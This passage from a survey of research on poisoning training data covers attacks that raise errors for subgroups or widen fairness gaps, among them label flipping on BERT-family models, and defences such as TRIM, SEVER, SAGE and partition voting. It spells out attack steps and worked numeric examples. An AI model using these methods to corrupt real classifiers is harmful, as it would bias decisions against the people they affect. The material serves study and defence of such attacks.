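Subgroups also tend to be easier to poison when the classes are poorly separated. In one poorly separated synthetic dataset, the hardest to attack of the four subgroups shown required poison equal to 3.5% of the training set. In a well separated one, the four subgroups shown required between just over 5% and just under 36%. Where the classes overlap, many points are already close to the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary is enough to misclassify them.

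On UCI Adult, Rose and colleagues attacked 2,736 groups of people with incomes of at most $50,000, defined by up to three characteristics. The difference in loss again predicted how hard a group was to attack. Among groups of similar size that the classifier had classified perfectly, a group was also easier to attack if more people with the same characteristics had incomes above $50,000. Those people's records already shift the classifier towards the prediction the attacker wants, just as mixed labels reduce the number of poison points in the theorem.

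This pattern was too weak to predict the result for individual groups. Among female clerical workers, those recorded as "not in family" required poison equal to 7% of the training set, or about 1,100 points, while those recorded as "unmarried" required only 2%, or about 310 points. The two groups were similar in size, and the classifier had classified every member of both correctly. An auditor can't reliably identify the most vulnerable groups from their descriptions alone, and would have to simulate attacks on them.

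These results come from linear classifiers, and a stronger attack could change the measured difficulties. A deep network can also curve its decision boundary around a subgroup, so data points that protect the subgroup when the classifier is linear may protect it less in a deep network.

### Larger networks and the size of the group

Gupta and colleagues tested whether larger networks are easier to poison. They ran 1,626 attacks on UCI Adult, CivilComments (a collection of internet comments labelled as toxic or not) and CelebA. Their attacker flips existing training labels instead of adding examples. At α = 2, the attacker has flipped two thirds of the subgroup's labels, leaving two false labels for each true one.

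| Data | Networks compared | Extra target damage in the largest, α = 1 | Extra target damage in the largest, α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCI Adult | Logistic regression and small networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | BERT Tiny to DistilBERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 | 0% | 22% |

The percentages are relative to the smallest model. Larger networks are usually more accurate before an attack, so they have more accuracy to lose. This doesn't fully explain the result, because at α = 2 DistilBERT had a lower final accuracy than BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 CivilComments subgroups.

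Model size mattered most for medium-sized subgroups. For a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, flipping two thirds of the labels caused 2 points of target damage in BERT Tiny and 82 points in BERT Medium. The smaller network still treated these comments like other non-toxic ones, while the larger one learned a separate rule for them. Learning separate rules normally helps a network serve small groups that differ from the majority, but it also lets the network learn a false rule about a group. In the largest subgroups, the poison changed every network's decisions by about the same amount. It had little effect on any network in the smallest annotated subgroups, where target damage averaged 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA.

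The evidence for this trend comes from networks that are fairly small by current standards, and on CelebA the advantage for attackers appeared only at the higher poisoning rates. The attack on ViT-Base in *(A)iSpy* is consistent with the trend but doesn't test it directly.

Gupta and colleagues found that larger subgroups tended to suffer more damage, whereas Rose and colleagues found no strong relationship with size. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measured the attacker's effort. Suppose an attacker needs 300 poison points to succeed against either of two subgroups, one with 100 members and one with 300. By Rose and colleagues' measure, the two are equally difficult to attack. At a fixed rate of α = 2 poison points per member, however, the attack on the smaller group uses only 200 points and fails, while the attack on the larger uses 600 and succeeds.

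The apparent effect of group size also depends on how vulnerability is measured. In the X-ray study, Kulkarni and colleagues tried three measures. Two showed that smaller groups were much more vulnerable, with rank correlations between −0.74 and −0.91. The third, which they used for their main results, showed a weak tendency in the opposite direction that could be due to chance. This measure compares the group's error rate with the overall rate, which a large group partly determines. If the error rate rises by 50 points in a group with 44% of the cases, the overall rate rises by 22 points and the gap widens by only 28. For a group with 6% of the cases, the same rise widens the gap by 47 points.

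Even with a single measure of vulnerability, the ranking of groups can depend on the network. Using missed pneumonia cases as the measure, Kulkarni and colleagues found that women were more vulnerable than men with a DenseNet121 but less vulnerable with a ResNet50 and an InceptionV3. With all three networks, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group and those aged 40 to 60 the least, excluding patients over 80, who were too few to measure reliably.

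## Poisoning that widens gaps between demographic groups

Some poisoning attacks aim to widen the difference between two groups rather than raise errors in one. They share the goal of Chai and Wang's attack on fairness, but change the training data instead of the inputs. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* that an attacker might want to bias loan decisions in their own favour, or to make a government agency's model look unfair and so discredit it.

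### A loss that sets two groups against each other

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, attacked the ratio between the approval rates of a disadvantaged and an advantaged group. Under a US employment guideline, this ratio should be at least 0.8. An approval rate changes only when somebody crosses the decision boundary, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Solans and colleagues therefore maximised a smooth substitute, computed on clean validation data:

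V = (total loss on the disadvantaged group, with everyone labelled "approve") + (p/m) × (total loss on the advantaged group, with everyone labelled "reject")

Here p is the number of disadvantaged people and m is the number of advantaged people. These labels replace the true outcomes. A high loss on them means that the classifier tends to reject the disadvantaged group and approve the advantaged one. The factor p/m gives the two groups equal total weight. With 100 disadvantaged and 900 advantaged people, each advantaged person counts a ninth as much as each disadvantaged person, so the attacker can't raise V mainly by increasing the loss on the larger group.

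The attacker then moves each poison point along the hypergradient of V. Suppose a lender uses two features, repayment history h and district d. District runs from −1, where only disadvantaged people live, to +1, where only advantaged people do. The lender approves anyone for whom w₁h + w₂d is above zero. Each weight is the average of its feature among training examples labelled "repaid" minus its average among those labelled "defaulted". There are 100 "repaid" examples, including the poison, and the weights start at (2, 0), so district has no effect at first.

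The validation data contain two disadvantaged people at d = −1 and two advantaged people at d = 1. In each pair, one person has h = 0.5 and the other has h = −0.5. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative of V is 0.46 with respect to the weight on h and 2 with respect to the weight on d, so the attacker gains most by increasing the weight on district. Moving one "repaid" example moves the weights by a hundredth as much, so the hypergradient is (0.0046, 0.02).

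As in earlier hypergradient attacks, the poison point starts with a false label. It is a defaulter labelled "repaid", at h = −0.5 and d = 0. One update with a step size of 25 moves it to (−0.38, 0.5). A second moves it to about d = 1, where the limits on feature values stop it. If 20 poison points move this way, the district weight rises to 0.2. The lender then approves people from the advantaged district with h above about −0.1 but requires h above about 0.1 from people in the other district.

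### Results with and without access to the model

Solans and colleagues first attacked logistic regression and linear support vector machines on synthetic datasets of 2,000 examples. A white-box attacker used the victim's model and training data. A second attacker optimised the poison on a surrogate model trained on separate data from the same source. Both attacks widened the gaps between groups, and did so more when the groups were already strongly separated in the original data.

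The next experiment used COMPAS, a collection of records on 6,167 people from Broward County, Florida, where the task is to predict whether someone will be rearrested within two years. Poison made up 5% to 30% of the data. The white-box attack widened the gap steadily as the amount of poison grew, with a more modest effect on accuracy. The surrogate attack became erratic above about 20% and sometimes cut accuracy sharply, which the model's owner would be more likely to notice. An attack designed only to cause errors widened the gap much less.

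Poisoned training data optimised on logistic regression also worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class. It had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

Solans and colleagues wanted to leave accuracy largely intact, but V contains no true outcomes and so does not reward accuracy. The accuracy that remained was probably preserved because the poison could shift the decision boundary only slightly.

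### Influence attacks and anchoring attacks

Mehrabi and colleagues compared a gradient-based attack with a much simpler one. Their influence attack maximises

average classification loss + λ × average of (z − z̄) × d

where z is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the other, z̄ is its average, and d is a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the approval side. The second average is the covariance between group and distance. Raising λ shifts the attack from causing errors towards separating the groups. The covariance can also rise without any decision changing, for example when an already approved member of the advantaged group moves further from the boundary.

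The attacker picks one data point for an advantaged person with a positive label and one for a disadvantaged person with a negative label, makes many copies of each, and moves the copies along the hypergradient. After each step, the attacker moves them back into the region an anomaly detector would accept.

Anchoring needs no gradients:

1. Choose an advantaged person with a negative label and a disadvantaged person with a positive label.
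2. Add poison points close to each of them, in the same group but with the opposite label.
3. Move any suspicious points back into the region that the detector accepts.

In the experiments, each poison point started as an exact copy of a chosen person's data with the label flipped. One version of the attack used people chosen at random, while the other used those with the most neighbours of the same group and label, so that each false label would affect more people.

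The influence attack widened the gaps most across German credit records, COMPAS and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected attribute. The anchoring attack was considerably faster and usually affected accuracy less. The comparison favours the influence attack, because its objective used the same test data on which the researchers measured the damage.

Both attacks generally outperformed the loss of Solans and colleagues, although anchoring did not in every case. Mehrabi and colleagues ran that loss inside their own influence attack, and their written formula omits the step that sets the labels against each group. With true labels, the loss would reward errors in both groups without specifically favouring one, so the result is weak evidence against the original method.

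### How a fairness constraint gives a few examples more weight

Developers can train a classifier under a fairness constraint, such as a limit on the equalized odds difference in the training data. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) found that such constraints can make poisoning more damaging, because the constraints compare groups' error rates regardless of group size.

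Suppose the training data cover 900 people in group A, of whom 450 would repay a loan, and 100 in group B, of whom 20 would. A classifier trained on these data gets everyone right. An attacker then adds 20 genuine repayers from group B who look like defaulters. An ordinary learner can misclassify all 20 and be wrong on about 2% of its training data, but its error rate among group B's repayers is then 50%. If the learner must satisfy exact equalized odds and cannot fit the poisoned examples, it has to reject half of group A's repayers too, which is 225 people.

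On clean test data, the classifier still approves group B's repayers but rejects half of group A's. The gap is 50 points, although there is none in the training data. If the attacker had instead added 20 such people to group A's repayers, the error rate among those repayers would have risen to only 4%.

Chang and colleagues' attack adds poisoned examples one at a time. It scores each candidate by adding its loss to a weighted estimate of the gap between groups if all the poison were copies of that candidate. The attacker picks the highest-scoring example, updates a simulated learner with one parameter-gradient step, and repeats. Every example keeps its true features and label in the sampling version, while the labelling version also lets the attacker flip labels.

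The researchers trained logistic regression on COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute. The table gives the equalized odds difference on test data, in percentage points, when the attacker added poison equal to 10% of the clean data.

| Poison | No constraint | Training gap at most 10 points | At most 1 point | Exactly equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Hard examples chosen at random | 19 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
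| Sampling attack that ignores fairness | 26 | 19 | 30 | 27 |
| Sampling attack on fair learners | Not tested | 29 | 37 | 53 |
| Labelling attack on fair learners | Not tested | 28 | 39 | 55 |

Allowing the attacker to flip labels added almost nothing to the attack's effect. Under the attacks on fair learners, classifiers trained with the strictest fairness constraint had the widest gap between groups and lost the most accuracy. When the poisoned data equaled 20% of the clean data, the constrained classifiers' accuracy fell close to that of always predicting the more common label.

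As the example suggests, most of the poison came from the smallest combination of group and label. The constrained classifiers lost more accuracy on the white majority, while the unconstrained one lost more on the Black minority. With 10% poison, the unconstrained classifier classified almost none of the poisoned points correctly, while the classifier with a one-point limit classified about 20% of them correctly. With 20% poison, that share rose to almost 40%, and accuracy on the clean training data fell.

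The setup probably exaggerates the damage, because Chang and colleagues took the examples that were hard for a trained classifier out of both the clean training data and the test data, then made them available to the attacker. But hard examples chosen at random did little harm, so most of the effect comes from careful selection.

### How far the finding holds

Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, retested Chang's attack and proposed an alternative. They objected that Chang's attack scores a candidate point as if the attacker had added many copies of it, which gives only a rough estimate of its effect. Their online-gradient attack scores each candidate together with the poisoned points already chosen. A parameter α sets the goal, from widening the gap between groups (α = 0) to reducing accuracy (α = 1). The simulated learner also includes the fairness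 constraint, which the most effective version of Chang's attack left out.

The table shows their results on COMPAS, with accuracy losses in percentage points. The first two columns are for a learner that limits the training gap, and the last column is for one that adjusts predictions after they are made to equalise error rates exactly.

| Attack | Gap at most 12 points | Gap at most 5 points | Exactly equal |
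| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (accuracy) | 95.0% | 94.8% | 87.7% |
| Chang's sampling attack | 12.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Van's sampling attack, α = 1 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Influence-function attack | 10.0 | 10.7 | 22.4 |
| Min-max attack | 5.9 | 7.4 | 19.9 |

Tightening the limit from 12 points to 5 increased the losses by only one or two points. Under the two general-purpose attacks at the bottom, the method with exactly equal error rates had far larger losses than the others. That method also works differently, so strictness alone may not explain its larger losses. The comparison has no unconstrained classifier, so it does not test Chang's broader claim that fair learners are easier to poison than ordinary ones.

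The gaps were also much smaller than in Chang's experiment. With exact equality, Chang's sampling attack raised the test gap from 9.5 to 15.6 points. Van's attack raised it to 19.0 with α = 0 but lowered it to 7.4 with α = 1. The smaller gap came with more errors, as in the earlier example of three lenders.

The clean accuracy of 95% is unusually high for COMPAS. The classifiers in Solans and colleagues' experiments got only about two thirds of cases right. Van and colleagues probably used similarly simplified data. The mechanism is convincing for small groups, but these experiments don't establish how large the effect is on ordinary data or in deep networks.

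### Attacking a representation that should hide the group

Some developers train a deep network to produce fair representations, which should contain no information about a protected attribute. If that works, no later classifier can use the representations to treat the groups differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, put the information back. They measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the groups:

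s = (μ₀ − μ₁)ᵀ (S₀ + S₁ + cI)⁻¹ (μ₀ − μ₁)

μ₀ and μ₁ are the averages of the two groups' representations, S₀ and S₁ describe the spread within each group, and the small constant c keeps the inverse stable. If the representation is a single number with a variance of 1 in each group, and c is negligible, the score is 0.5 when the averages are 1 apart and 2 when they are 2 apart.

The attacker raises s through gradient matching, changing the features of some training examples so that training on them moves the weights in the direction that increases s. The class labels and recorded groups stay correct. A penalty on the size and number of changes keeps the poisoned examples close to the original records. In one test, the penalty cut the total change by a third without weakening the attack.

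Liu and colleagues attacked four fair-representation methods on the Adult census data and German credit records, poisoning 5–15% of the training data. Their attacker knew the victim's network and training procedure. They measured success by how much better a classifier could predict the protected attribute from the poisoned representation. Gradient matching beat anchoring in most settings, even though the anchoring attackers could flip labels or change the recorded group, and choose any training example to copy. One version of anchoring occasionally did best, but anchoring was unreliable, and some versions that worked with 10% poison failed with 15%.

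The researchers also derived a minimum share of poison for gradient matching:

share ≥ c′ + (αC/2) × (1 + σ²/(n‖g‖²))

Here c′ is a small constant, α is the learning rate, C limits how fast the gradients change, σ measures their noise, n is the batch size and g is the gradient the attacker wants. If αC/2 is 2%, σ²/‖g‖² is 100 and c′ is negligible, the minimum is 4% with batches of 100 and 10% with batches of 25. Smaller batches should therefore make the attack harder. The proof assumes that each poisoned example produces the attacker's gradient on average, but small changes to real records may not achieve this.

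### Correctly labelled faces

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, published in 2023, Zeng, Yue and colleagues used altered photographs to bias classifiers that predict whether a face is attractive, smiling or young. To attack smiling men, for example, the attacker perturbs their photographs so that the network represents them more like women. The attacker keeps the label "smiling" and adds a term to the attack's objective to preserve the smile. The classifier's boundary then shifts so that real smiling men are easier to misclassify.

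One version moves the group's representations as a whole. The other trains an extra classifier to recognise gender and alters each photograph separately. Both use projected gradient descent and require no test data. The victim retrains only the last part of the network.

The table gives the statistical parity difference, in percentage points, between men and women for a ResNet-18 trained with 5% poisoned data. FairFace, like CelebA, is a collection of face photographs.

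| Task | No attack | Strongest attack from Chang's study | Whole-group attack | Photo-by-photo attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attractiveness, CelebA | 1.6 | 9.6 | 52.6 | 26.8 |
| Smiling, CelebA | 2.0 | 2.6 | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| Age, CelebA | 5.1 | 8.3 | 42.7 | 47.4 |
| Age, FairFace | 5.2 | 9.6 | 28.9 | 31.2 |

The whole-group attack also lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, by 2.5 to 11.3 points. The earlier attacks were at a disadvantage because Chang and colleagues designed them for learners with fairness constraints, and these classifiers had none. Some figures for the other two networks are identical across tasks, which looks like a copying error.

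Zeng and colleagues' defence, robust-fair training, resembles adversarial training. An inner search perturbs each training image to increase a smooth version of the fairness gap. The outer step then trains the network on the perturbed images. It averages the loss within each group and then across groups, so every group counts equally.

With twice as much poison, the defence roughly halved the gap caused by the whole-group attack on all four tasks. For attractiveness, the gap fell from 44.0 to 20.5 points, still far above the original 1.6. Against the photo-by-photo attack on smiling, the gap fell only from 9.2 to 8.6 points. The training data contained equal numbers from each group, so these tests provide little evidence about small groups. Where one group is rare, averaging by group would give its few examples more weight, and Chang's attack exploits this extra weight.

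### Matching labels to groups without gradients

*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) introduced the Proportional Fairness Attack, which aims at the most unequal outcome possible. In that outcome, the classifier approves everyone in the advantaged group and nobody in the other, so the statistical parity difference and the equalized odds difference both reach 100 points.

Their theorem concerns naive Bayes, which chooses the label y with the highest value of

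P(y) × P(group | y) × P(feature 1 | y) × P(feature 2 | y) × …

The attacker adds training examples in which every advantaged person is labelled "approve" and every disadvantaged person "reject". The other features are random, and the two labels end up equally common. As the amount of poison grows without limit, the other features stop distinguishing the labels and group membership becomes decisive. The theorem guarantees total separation for a large enough amount of poison, but gives no useful bound on that amount.

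Suppose there are 200 clean examples, 100 approved and 100 rejected, with 50 people from each group under each label. Each of two yes-or-no features is "yes" for 80% of approved people and 20% of rejected ones. A disadvantaged applicant has "yes" for both, which favours approval by 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. After the attacker adds 200 poison examples, 100 per group, group membership favours rejection by 3 to 1, but the features still favour approval by about 3.4 to 1, so the applicant is approved. With 400 poison examples, group membership favours rejection by 5 to 1 and the features favour approval by only 2.25 to 1, so the applicant is rejected.

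The practical attack uses real records and doesn't require the victim model to be differentiable. The attacker trains a surrogate model and uses it to find people whose predicted outcome doesn't match their group, such as disadvantaged people the surrogate would approve. They add copies of these records with the label switched to match the group, retrain the surrogate and repeat. In each round, a formula based on naive Bayes determines which group to add to. The attacker prepares 100 candidate datasets and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and disparity on held-out data.

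The table compares the attack with random anchoring when the attacker adds as many poison examples as there are clean ones. For anchoring, it uses the candidate dataset with the widest gaps. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| Model and data | Accuracy, anchoring | Equalized odds difference, anchoring | Accuracy, Proportional Fairness Attack | Equalized odds difference, Proportional Fairness Attack |
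| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, German credit | −6.5 | +37.0 | −23.5 | +82.8 |
| Logistic regression, drug use | −14.5 | +43.9 | −24.4 | +83.4 |
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | −13.4 | +66.5 | −28.1 | +77.0 |
| Decision tree, German credit | −10.0 | +21.4 | −21.5 | +76.5 |
| Decision tree, drug use | −13.2 | +11.3 | −20.5 | +72.9 |
| Decision tree, COMPAS | −1.7 | −3.6 | −30.6 | +77.5 |

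Accuracy fell by more than 20 points in 10 of Chan and Tong's 12 combinations of model and data, though they describe the effect as comparable to that of earlier attacks or only slightly worse. Some loss is unavoidable at the widest possible gap, where the classifier predicts from gender alone. Given the share of positive labels in each group, such a classifier would be right for about 51% of the COMPAS training data, 59% of the drug-use data and 62% of the German data. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would therefore have to accept a smaller gap.

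### When gradients are worth the trouble

Chan and Tong compared their attack only with anchoring, so their results don't show whether it beats gradient-based poisoning. Their attack has a clear advantage against decision trees, which have no useful gradients and which resisted the poison that Solans and colleagues had optimised on logistic regression. An attacker using it can also compare candidate datasets on the actual fairness measure, whereas a gradient-based attacker has to optimise a smooth substitute for that measure.

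The attack depends on false labels, however. An attacker who can't change labels can still use Liu's or Zeng's method, both of which use gradients to find small changes to the features. Chang's sampling attack uses gradients only to simulate training, and adds correctly labelled records of real people to the training data. This seriously damaged small models under fairness constraints.

Gradients may also reduce the amount of poison an attacker needs. Zeng and colleagues opened gaps of up to 53 points with 5% poison, while the largest effects in Chan and Tong's study required as much poisoned data as clean data. The two studies used different models, data and attacker powers, so the contrast is only suggestive. A fair test would compare both kinds of attack on the same model and clean data, with the same number of poison examples and the same control over labels.

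## Detecting and limiting poisoned training data

To defend against poisoning, a classifier's owner can remove suspicious training examples, limit how much a few examples can influence the result, or test the trained classifier on trusted data. Jagielski and colleagues' impossibility theorem rules out automatic protection only for learners that treat each subgroup separately, so a filter may still help with real networks. Whether it helps depends on how closely the poison matches the filter's assumptions.

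### Looking for high losses and unusual gradients

TRIM, originally a defence for linear regression, assumes that poisoned examples are hard to fit. The owner has to estimate m, the number of poisoned examples in a training set of n.

1. Train on all n examples.
2. Compute the loss on each example and keep the n − m examples with the lowest losses.
3. Train again on those, recompute the loss on all n examples, and repeat until the selection stops changing.

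TRIM can fail when poisons outnumber genuine examples in a subgroup. Suppose a subgroup has 20 genuine examples and 30 poisons with a false label, and the classifier gives the same output for all 50. After training, it assigns the false label a probability of 60%, so the loss is 0.51 on each poison and 0.92 on each genuine example. TRIM then removes the genuine examples first because their loss is higher. With only 10 poisons, the loss would be 1.10 on each poison and 0.41 on each genuine example, and TRIM would remove the poisons first. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked a subgroup in a logistic regression experiment with 20 genuine points and 30 poisons, TRIM discarded genuine data and made the damage worse.

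SEVER finds the direction in which the training examples' parameter gradients vary most, removes the examples that lie farthest out along it, and retrains. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of 95 genuine examples scatter around zero with a variance of 1 for each weight. Five poisoned examples all have the gradient (6, 0). They raise the variance along the first weight to about 2.7, so SEVER uses that direction. Each poisoned example's squared distance from the average is about 32, compared with about 1 for a typical genuine example. If the poisoned examples' gradients were (1.5, 0), however, the variance would hardly rise, and about 15 genuine examples would lie farther out than any poisoned one.

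### Looking at internal features

Spectral signatures applies a similar calculation to the network's internal representations of the training examples. Activation clustering divides each class's representations into two groups and treats the smaller group as poison. Both methods are designed for backdoors, where the trigger gives the poisoned images a shared feature that genuine images lack. A subpopulation attack puts false labels on ordinary members of the subgroup, so its poison has no such feature. Activation clustering can also split a class that contains no poison, for example by separating photographs with an unusual background.

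### Four filters against subpopulation attacks

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM and SEVER on UTKFace clusters, using a network in which only the last layer was trained on the poisoned data. They gave both filters the exact number of poisoned samples, which a real owner would not know. The table shows target damage in percentage points at a poisoning rate of 2, or two poisoned samples for each genuine member of the cluster.

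| Cluster | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM completely undid the worst attack but slightly worsened the mildest one. The first result does not fit the simple majority example, in which a filter fails once poisons outnumber genuine members. TRIM may have succeeded because the network had only one trainable layer and could not learn a separate rule for the cluster, which left the poisons hard to fit. At a poisoning rate of 1, average damage across four clusters fell from 19 points to 14 with TRIM and 9 with SEVER. On film reviews, TRIM did not protect the smaller BERT setup and reduced the damage to the larger one by only about 8%.

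TRIM always removes m examples, so each poison it misses costs the owner a genuine example. The backdoor filters removed far more data.

| Filter and data | Poisons found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after | Collateral damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation clustering, UTKFace | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 | 3.8 |
| Spectral signatures, UTKFace | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
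| Activation clustering, IMDB | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 | 1.3 |
| Spectral signatures, IMDB | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 | 0.6 |

Activation clustering found all of the few dozen poisoned faces, but it discarded about 1,800 of the 7,000 training images to do so. The damage to the target hardly fell, probably because the method also discarded many genuine members of the cluster. On the film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the data and about 15% of the poisons, which is no better than removing data at random.

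A filter can do much better if its designer knows the attack. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) studies an attack whose poisons lie very close together near the average of the opposite class. Flagging examples unusually close to their neighbours identified the poisons perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The same rule would not flag poisons that are spread out.

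### Cleaning from a few verified examples

SAGE, a filter that Han and colleagues introduced in 2026, starts from examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. The main CIFAR-10 tests used only 22 of these, two clean images from each class and two known poisons. SAGE computes the cosine similarity, s, between each training image and each verified image, using their representations in a network trained on other photographs (CIFAR-100). Each verified image then gets a weight of exp(τs), where τ is a constant learned in advance. SAGE removes the training image if the known poisons receive at least half of the total weight.

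Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.5 to both known poisons and 0.3 to all 20 clean images. With τ = 13, the poisons' share of the weight is 57%, so SAGE removes the image. With τ = 3.5, their share is 17%, so SAGE keeps it. The paper lists both values of τ for what appear to be the same settings, so anyone reproducing the method would have to check τ.

The table shows the results for poisons altered by up to 16/255, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images and 20 trials per attack.

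| Attack | Success without defence | Success after SAGE | Poisons removed | Genuine images removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 25% | 0% | 497 | 272 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 0% | 496 | 336 |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 5% | 480 | 417 |

Attack success was also at most 5% at the other two budgets. A filter called EPIC, which drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest, held the gradient-matching attack to 5% success, as SAGE did, but discarded about 20,200 images. Only about 60 of them were poisons, compared with about 200 expected in a random selection of that size, so EPIC must have stopped the attack in some way other than by finding the poisons.

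After gradient matching, accuracy with SAGE was about 90%, compared with 95% for the undefended network. Differences in how the networks were retrained are a more likely cause of this drop than the removal of images, which probably had little effect. Deep k-NN, which flags images whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours, removed only about 225 images and ended with nearly the same accuracy as SAGE.

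SAGE was less effective in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, it found about half of the poisons, and the success rate of Bullseye Polytope fell from 30% to 10%. With 20 trials, this is a drop from six successes to two, which could be due to chance. Against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, SAGE cut success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%. Activation clustering did better on one of these, cutting the success rate from 91% to 4%, but had almost no effect on the other three.

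The two known poisons may be hard to obtain. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert would have to inspect about 200 at random to encounter two. In earlier research cited by Han and colleagues, professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. At that rate, the expert would need to inspect about 1,400 images to identify two. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poison is mistakenly included in the verified clean set, or if attackers deliberately make their poisons unlike one another, which would undermine the assumption that a few known poisons resemble the rest.

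### Voting among models trained on separate data

Certified defences limit the effect of poisoned examples without trying to find them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part and predicts the class with the most votes. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the example itself, assigns each example to a part, so an attacker who adds an example can't change which parts the others go to.

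Suppose 50 models vote on an image: 31 for "cat", 15 for "dog" and 4 for other classes. One added example affects a single part, so it can change at most one vote. The worst change takes a vote from "cat" and gives it to "dog", which narrows the gap of 16 by 2. After seven such changes "cat" leads by 24 to 22, and after eight the classes tie at 23. The prediction is therefore safe against eight poisons if ties go to "cat" and against seven if they go to "dog". In general, the number of poisons tolerated is

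(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and a rival, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 if not. The guarantee is the smallest such number over all rivals. Deleting an example also changes at most one vote. Altering one may count as a deletion plus an addition, and so change two votes.

The guarantee can't exceed half the number of models. To tolerate 500 additions on CIFAR-10, the owner would need at least 1,000 models that all agree, each trained on about 50 images. On the easier MNIST digits, *Deep Partition Aggregation* certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 additions or deletions. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger alone does not fool a model trained on clean data.

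Later voting methods gave stronger guarantees. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 3.87 on CIFAR-10 without lowering clean accuracy. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) added a second round of voting that uses the models' logits to choose between the two leading classes, and reported improvements of about 12–27% over the best earlier results.

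These guarantees assume that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many flipped labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 for "cat", ties go to "cat", and changing any model's vote takes at least 40 flips. The attacker has to change four votes, which takes at least 160 flips, so the prediction is safe against 159. The vote count alone would guarantee safety against only three flips.

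On CIFAR-10, this method certified half of the correctly classified test images against 219 label flips (0.4% of the labels) with 10 models, and against 173 flips with 1,000 models. A single network trained on all the data still had some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flips, so splitting the data isn't always the best protection. These figures cover only label flips on genuine images, and they hold exactly only for infinitely wide networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe partition voting as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

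### Genuine examples that look like poison

Rare but genuine examples can also have high losses and unusual gradients. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects small groups by using EPIC on poisoned versions of two datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group was blond men. In Waterbirds, the smallest group was waterbirds shown on land. EPIC removed examples from the smallest group at about the same rate as the poisons, and examples from the larger groups much less often.

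To measure the harm, they compared the normal filter with a version that could not remove any under-represented examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Data and attack | Worst group, small groups kept | Worst group, normal filter | Overall, small groups kept | Overall, normal filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0 | 55.8 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
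| Waterbirds, subpopulation attack | 59.1 | 55.3 | 94.6 | 94.2 |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2 | 43.5 | 95.8 | 94.6 |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8 | 40.5 | 93.9 | 94.0 |

On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell by 14.3 points while overall accuracy did not fall, so an owner who checked only the overall figure would think the filter had done no harm. The Waterbirds differences are less certain because results varied by several points between runs. The experiment may also exaggerate the problem, because the attackers made the poisons from images of the smallest group in the gradient-matching test and gave them the same class label as that group in the other tests.

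Methods that help small groups can also mistake poisons for minority examples. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first network misclassified, then trains again. On CelebA it gave extra weight to 96.7% of the blond men but also to 99.9% of the backdoor poisons. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers withheld the extra weight from the poisons. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a mislabelled poison very probably has a higher loss than a genuine minority example. Any method that gives extra weight to high-loss examples will then favour the poison over the minority example. TRIM, by contrast, would remove the poison before the minority example, as long as the owner did not overestimate the number of poisons.

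*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports similar evidence from a different kind of filter, which removes training examples to protect privacy. On coloured digits, the filter removed examples from minority groups more often and lowered accuracy more for those groups. The networks also memorised a planted minority example more strongly than a majority one.

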